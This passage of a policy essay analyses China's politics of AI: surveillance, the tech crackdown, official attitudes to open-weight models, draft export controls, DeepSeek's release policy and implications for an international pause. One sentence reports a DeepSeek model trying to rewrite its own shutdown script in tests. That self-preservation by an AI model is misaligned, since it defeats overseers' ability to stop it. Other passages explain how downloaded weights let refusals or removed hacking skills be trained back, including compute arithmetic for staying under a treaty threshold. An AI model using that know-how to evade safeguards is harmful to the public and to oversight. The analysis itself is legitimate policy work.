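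The unrest data come from news reports, which is a weakness. Police who are good at watching crowds may also be good at keeping protests out of the news, so unrest could have fallen less than it appears. Beraja and colleagues also warn against concluding that AI is the main reason for China's stability, or that repression is the main source of its innovation.

Their findings count against the assumption that an autocracy must choose between its own security and advanced technology. They are weaker evidence about whether the Party needs frontier models, because facial recognition requires nothing close to superintelligence. Beijing could agree to stop the largest training runs and still use all its surveillance cameras. A pause would threaten the Party's system of control only if its leaders expected much stronger AI to make that system much better.

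### How AI can mislead the rulers

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI can also weaken autocracies. Rulers need to know what people think and whether policies are working. Democratic leaders learn this from elections and a free press, but in an autocracy people keep quiet and officials report what their superiors want to hear. An AI system trained on those reports will repeat their errors, and leaders may trust it more than they trust their officials.

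Suppose a ministry asks an AI system whether farmers support a new land policy. If censors have deleted the farmers' complaints and local officials have reported success, the system may answer that the policy is popular. The ministry then extends the policy, officials report more success, and the next version of the system is trained on those reports. Rules that require companies to filter politically sensitive material out of training data could make this worse, because officials may later use the resulting models. The AI Plus programme encourages the use of AI in government services, city management and public safety.

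This argument isn't backed by measurements like those in *AI-tocracy*, but the two are compatible. Cameras can prevent a protest and so keep leaders from learning that people were angry enough to hold one. Leaders would slow down for this reason only if they noticed the problem, and Farrell and colleagues expect much of the bias to be invisible to them. The government is more likely to keep using AI and make worse decisions, perhaps including decisions about how dangerous the AI is.

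### The crackdown on technology companies

The halt to Ant Group's share sale in November 2020 began a campaign that was costly for China's technology industry. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market power. In July they removed the ride-hailing company Didi's app from stores, days after it had raised $4.4 billion in New York, and the government banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects. In August it limited children to about three hours of online games a week. Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value. Alibaba's shares fell by about four-fifths between October 2020 and October 2022.

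The Party therefore accepts large economic losses when it wants to bring an industry under control. But political control was only one of its aims. Ant's lending posed financial risks, Alibaba pressured merchants not to sell on rival sites, and officials worried about the cost of raising children. Some of the fall in share prices came from the pandemic and American threats to remove Chinese companies from stock exchanges.

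The campaign mostly spared frontier AI. In June 2021 the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Alibaba announced one with 10 trillion that November, seven months after the government fined it over its shopping business. These models were among the largest in the world, but they were less capable than their size suggests because they used only a small part of their parameters at a time. The campaign may have slowed AI indirectly by leaving companies with less money and investors with less confidence, but it is hard to separate this from the effects of the pandemic and American chip controls.

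The pressure eased as growth weakened. In March 2022, 16 months after the Ant decision, Vice-Premier Liu He promised friendlier policies for markets and said the campaign would end soon. In January 2023 a senior central bank official said that work on the finance businesses of 14 internet companies was basically complete. In February 2025 Xi met technology executives in Beijing, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, who had criticized regulators before the Ant decision.

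Beijing kept up the hardest pressure for one and a half to two years, then decided it needed the companies. A five-year pause like the one in Plan A would require much more patience. The comparison isn't exact, because Beijing bore the cost of the crackdown alone, whereas a mutual pause would also hold back the Americans. Still, the reversal is an example of China's leaders abandoning an expensive policy on their own authority.

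### Deployment and frontier development

Concern for Party rule clearly affects AI deployment in China. It determines which chatbots people can use and what answers they get, and in 2023 it kept at least one product off the market for months. It seems to have little effect on frontier development, and it helps in some ways, because the state buys AI for policing and protects Chinese companies from foreign chatbots.

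This could change if stronger models became harder to censor. A chatbot answers one question at a time, but an agent may work for days, read thousands of pages and write its own instructions. A test with 2,000 questions can't cover everything it might do. If companies couldn't make such agents politically reliable, officials might keep them from the public. The laboratories would lose sales and might invest less. But the Party could still let the army, the police and selected companies use the agents, and it could fund the next generation of models itself.

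A company that became powerful through AI would also worry the Party. The crackdown suggests that officials would punish its owners or take more control of it. The research might then continue under closer supervision, and it would slow down only if the new managers were less competent or the best engineers left.

Chen's proposed laws on research and development are the most likely way for political control to extend to frontier AI development. If they required approval before a large training run, Beijing would gain a power it would also need for a pause. The Cyberspace Administration knows a good deal about the models companies offer to the public, but its registration rules give it no routine way to learn what they are training in private.

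## Whether China's leaders are hostile to open-source AI

China's chatbot rules work because the company running each chatbot answers to the government for what the chatbot says. If a company publishes a model's weights, users can run the model themselves without going through a company. Some people therefore expect the Party to turn against open-source AI, and think this would slow China's AI development.

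The argument that China's leaders are hostile to open-source AI is common, but no prominent writer seems to have made it at length. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reports speculation that open models "will threaten Chinese Communist Party rule by empowering anti-Party dissidents", but names nobody who holds this view and then rejects it. Just Security's *Open Source AI* calls a China-backed open-source ecosystem "almost paradoxical", given the Party's demand for censorship. That inference relies on the Party's treatment of speech, which is weak evidence of its attitude to open model weights.

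IANS's *Chinese govt fears open source AI could undermine information control* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that offers some more direct evidence. According to the report, Party officials fear that people could use advanced AI to get around censorship. But they also fear cyberattacks, scams, terrorism and biological weapons, as most governments do.

### What the Party gives up when a company publishes weights

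A company can censor a chatbot by training the model to refuse some questions and by running filters on its own servers. People who download the weights don't get the filters, as Liu (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. They do get the trained refusals, but they can remove them with further training, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1.

Nobody can undo the release of an open-weight model. Cheung and Wang (2026) point out in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that once people have modified the files and passed them on, neither the developer nor the regulator can see where they went. Many of those people are abroad. Developers have built more than 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore's national AI programme has used it to build a model.

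Webster doubts that any of this endangers the Party. People in China must prove their identity to get online, and the state monitors platforms with large audiences, so it could probably trace anyone who used an uncensored model to organise a revolt. Webster adds that the most capable models can need hardware worth millions of dollars to run at full capacity.

The point about surveillance is stronger than the one about hardware. A dissident can produce a pamphlet on a laptop, using a much smaller model than Moonshot's Kimi K3. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. Holding them would take 18 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would have cost over half a million dollars in 2025. Reaching readers is harder than producing the pamphlet, and open weights don't help with that.

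A ban on Chinese open weights would also leave foreign ones available. Meta published the weights of its Muse Glimmer model in August 2026, according to Zhou. The Party might well prefer its citizens to download a Chinese model, which at least starts out with the Party's views built in. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, warns that these built-in controls spread abroad as foreigners adopt Chinese models. Open release can therefore extend the Party's influence over what people read as well as weaken it.

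### What Beijing has said about open source

Chinese official documents have favoured open source for years. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China called on countries to make AI technology available under open-source terms. The State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025 supports open-source communities and encourages universities to count open-source work towards students' credits and teachers' assessments. According to Cowhig, the plan's aims for global cooperation also include open-source technology.

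Xi's July 2026 speech included the line "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some foreign observers took this as an unconditional endorsement of open weights. Webster disagrees, because the line was part of the first of four proposals, and the second was about keeping AI secure and controllable. The phrase "open source and openness" also goes back to a 2017 national plan, where it meant sharing technology in general. Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them.

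Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 the day before the speech, and within a day the model overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). The government then had ten days to stop Moonshot from publishing the weights, but Moonshot published them on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule.

The main official warnings about open models come from TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. Its second version, from September 2025, warned that flaws in an open model spread to everything people build on it, and that criminals can adapt such models to do harm. The self-improving AI described in the third version, from September 2026, would be even harder to contain if thousands of people had the weights. But the framework is guidance without legal force, and Moonshot published an even stronger model seven weeks after the third version.

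### Controls on exports

A government can welcome open models at home and still worry about giving technology to foreigners. In the summer of 2026, China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including open ones, according to three unnamed people cited in a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Officials also discussed making leaks of AI technology a national security offence and restricting who could fund AI start-ups. In April, the state planning agency had ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China.

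These measures would keep technology and companies out of foreign hands. They are weak evidence of hostility to open models inside China, since no reports of the meetings mention anyone raising what Chinese citizens might do with such models. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported on 8 July that analysts thought regulation might change soon, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 eight days later.

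The draft export controls of 16 October were milder than the summer's talks had suggested. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they cover 23 AI technologies, including ones involving models, agents and computing clusters. The details below come from the commerce ministry's explanation in Xinhua, except the rule on sensitive state data, which comes from Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

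| What a company wants to do | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Share technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| Publish new technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Let foreigners use a restricted model through a website, app or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Run a restricted model in its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
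| Install a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Export licence |
| Export AI technology that writes and mutates malicious code | Forbidden |
| Export the core technology of models trained on key sensitive state data | Forbidden |

Under these rules, a company could publish a restricted model to the whole world more easily than it could install it for one foreign customer. A government hostile to open source is unlikely to have written them that way. The ministry's spokesperson said the two main considerations behind the AI controls were encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable.

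Even with an automatic licence, a company has to tell the government what it is about to release, and officials could later make approval less automatic. From 16 October until the final list takes effect, the ministries' announcement also requires companies to register before they transfer or license any listed technology abroad. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing, according to a CCTV-affiliated account cited in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the draft as a message that Beijing isn't cutting off the flow of models but could.

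Any model that is good at programming can write some malicious code, so officials will have to decide whether the ban on malicious-code technology ever covers a general model's weights. The draft also restricts AI that helps to find software vulnerabilities, a skill in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 outscored Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one test. GLM-5.3 is already public and would be exempt, but the restriction could apply to its successor.

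### What Chinese companies have done

So far, Chinese companies have limited their own releases more than the state has. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing it. The Next Web reported in October that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, still far above its predecessor's 33 percent. Anyone with the weights can try to train the missing skills back in.

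On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy on which models it will release. The policy sets out separate approvals for online services and for weights, so DeepSeek may offer a model as a chatbot without letting people download it. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes how the company will rate each model on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control:

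- L1 models are weaker than the best open model in that area. DeepSeek can publish them under its standard procedures.
- L2 models match or beat the best open model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse how close they come to its red lines, reduce the risks, test them without filters and get approval from its ethics committee.
- L3 models match or beat the leading closed models. DeepSeek can publish them only if it documents a sufficient safety margin below the red lines.

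About a week earlier, the safety organisation Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the provider's filters, and in 12 percent with them. It is therefore sensible to require testing without filters. But DeepSeek's own staff will do the testing, and the ethics committee consists mainly of employees, with outside experts invited when necessary.

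The ratings are also relative, so a dangerous model can count as L1 if somebody has already published a more dangerous one. If American companies paused while DeepSeek kept going, the closed models used for comparison would stop improving and DeepSeek's models would reach L3 sooner. An American pause could therefore lead DeepSeek to publish less.

Alibaba has gone back and forth on whether to release its best models. It kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed and, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, did the same with Qwen 3.7. It published the weights of its top Qwen 3.8 models, then kept Qwen4-Max closed in November, as Bloomberg reported. Webster thinks Alibaba closed the Qwen 3.6 model for commercial reasons, because it has a large cloud business and can serve customers itself. Chinese media described a dispute inside the company in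 January between engineers who wanted to release everything and managers who wanted revenue. Technicians at Moonshot told The Strategist about a similar split between their research and marketing teams. None of this suggests that the Party ordered Alibaba to close its models.

### Why Beijing supports open weights

China's shortage of chips is one reason for openness. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 percent of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. DeepSeek's researchers estimated a lag of three to six months in October, but Liang was talking about computing power, and he had reason to stress the shortage because he was seeking investment. Open release lets developers around the world improve Chinese models, and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to them. It also means a start-up doesn't have to serve every user with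 chips it needs for training.

Open models also put pressure on American companies' prices. Zhou celebrates that Chinese models cost a fraction of what closed American ones do, and presents this as a challenge to the American business model. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns in *Red Lines* (2026) that the prices are designed to undercut American competitors. It is less clear that the state planned this. Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024, and its product director, Li Zixuan, said the company changed its mind after seeing how famous R1 had made DeepSeek. Li also thought a Chinese company had to be open to enter the American market, because "people just don't accept your API" (paid access through the company's own servers).

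Influence abroad is another reason for China's leaders to support open models. Twenty-nine countries joined the World AI Cooperation Organization as founding members in July, and Cheung and Wang think that access to models is the main thing China offers them. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, writes that countries that use Chinese open models will naturally accept the technical standards and rules that come with them. This is one scholar's hope, and a country can download a Chinese model such as Qwen without having to vote with China.

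Chinese officials also want to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. A ministry or bank with its own copy of a model can use it offline on classified data, and can't lose access the way Anthropic's customers lost access to two models in June, when the US government intervened. This explains why the Chinese state wants to have the weights, but not why it would let Chinese companies publish them, since it could get them from those companies privately.

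The first two explanations seem to account best for the timing, since companies opened their models when they were behind and needed attention. If so, support for open weights may weaken as Chinese models catch up. A company with the best model has less need to give it away, and Beijing would have more to lose by allowing it. The desire for influence abroad would still be a reason to release models, though perhaps only older ones.

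### What would show that the support is conditional

Chinese scholars are already discussing conditions for open-sourcing AI. In May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control at a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court. Companies would only have to register basic open-source technology, while frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. In principle, companies could not publish core technology that affects national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to forbid the release of model weights that could help people make biological weapons or find security flaws. Neither proposal is law, but by late July a CCTV commentary account was explaining the idea of levels of control to the public.

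Webster expects officials to restrict releases only when they see a security risk that they can't reduce in other ways and that outweighs the benefits. A cyberattack on China using a Chinese model, or a demonstration that a model can help design a pathogen, might persuade them. But they may think they have time. If American models are about six months ahead, the Americans should run into new dangers first, and Beijing could then block the next Chinese release.

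The clearest sign that Chinese leaders' support for open-source AI is conditional would be a government order to withhold weights that a company wanted to publish. Replacing the automatic licence with a full review would be nearly as clear a sign. A company's own decision to close a model is much weaker evidence, because the company may only want the revenue.

The scope of any ban would indicate what the leaders feared. If they feared hackers or foreign rivals, they would probably restrict the strongest models, especially those good at finding security flaws. If they feared dissidents, they would also have to restrict small models that write persuasively, and stop people in China from downloading them. The scholars' proposals and the October draft are much closer to the first kind of ban.

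### What open weights mean for a pause

A pause can stop companies from training new models, but it can't remove models people have already downloaded. If every lab had stopped in early December, anyone with enough chips could have kept using Kimi K3.1 Pro and training it further.

That further training can be small enough to escape a treaty's limits. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion of its parameters at a time, and a common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active parameter for each token, or word fragment, that the model reads. MIRI's draft treaty leaves runs below 10^22 operations unrestricted. Since

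6 × (1.04 × 10^11) × (1.6 × 10^10) ≈ 10^22,

a group could train Kimi K3 on about 16 billion more tokens without needing approval. This wouldn't produce a superintelligence, but it could be enough to restore dangerous skills that a developer had removed. The hardware would offer inspectors some help, because 18 H100s are just over the limit of 16 above which MIRI's draft requires monitoring. Smaller open models would run on equipment that no inspector would ever see.

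An agreement would also have to cover publication. If it banned only training, companies could still publish the weights of their stronger private models during the pause. Every country outside the agreement could then start from a much higher level of capability.

Open weights make it riskier for whoever is ahead in AI to pause alone, because others can build on the last published model without repeating the work behind it. If Chinese companies kept publishing their models' weights while American ones paused, Russia and other states with weak laboratories would catch up as well.

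On the other hand, open weights can make pausing less dangerous for a government that fears being left behind. If China raced during a pause but kept publishing its models, the United States could download them, so it would need less trust in China before pausing. But a government that broke a pause to get ahead would have a strong reason to stop publishing.

Open weights also let outsiders see how good Chinese models are. CAISI can download and test DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models without the Chinese government's permission. If the Party turned against open source, Chinese laboratories could keep building stronger models in private, and American officials would know less about them when deciding whether to trust a pause.
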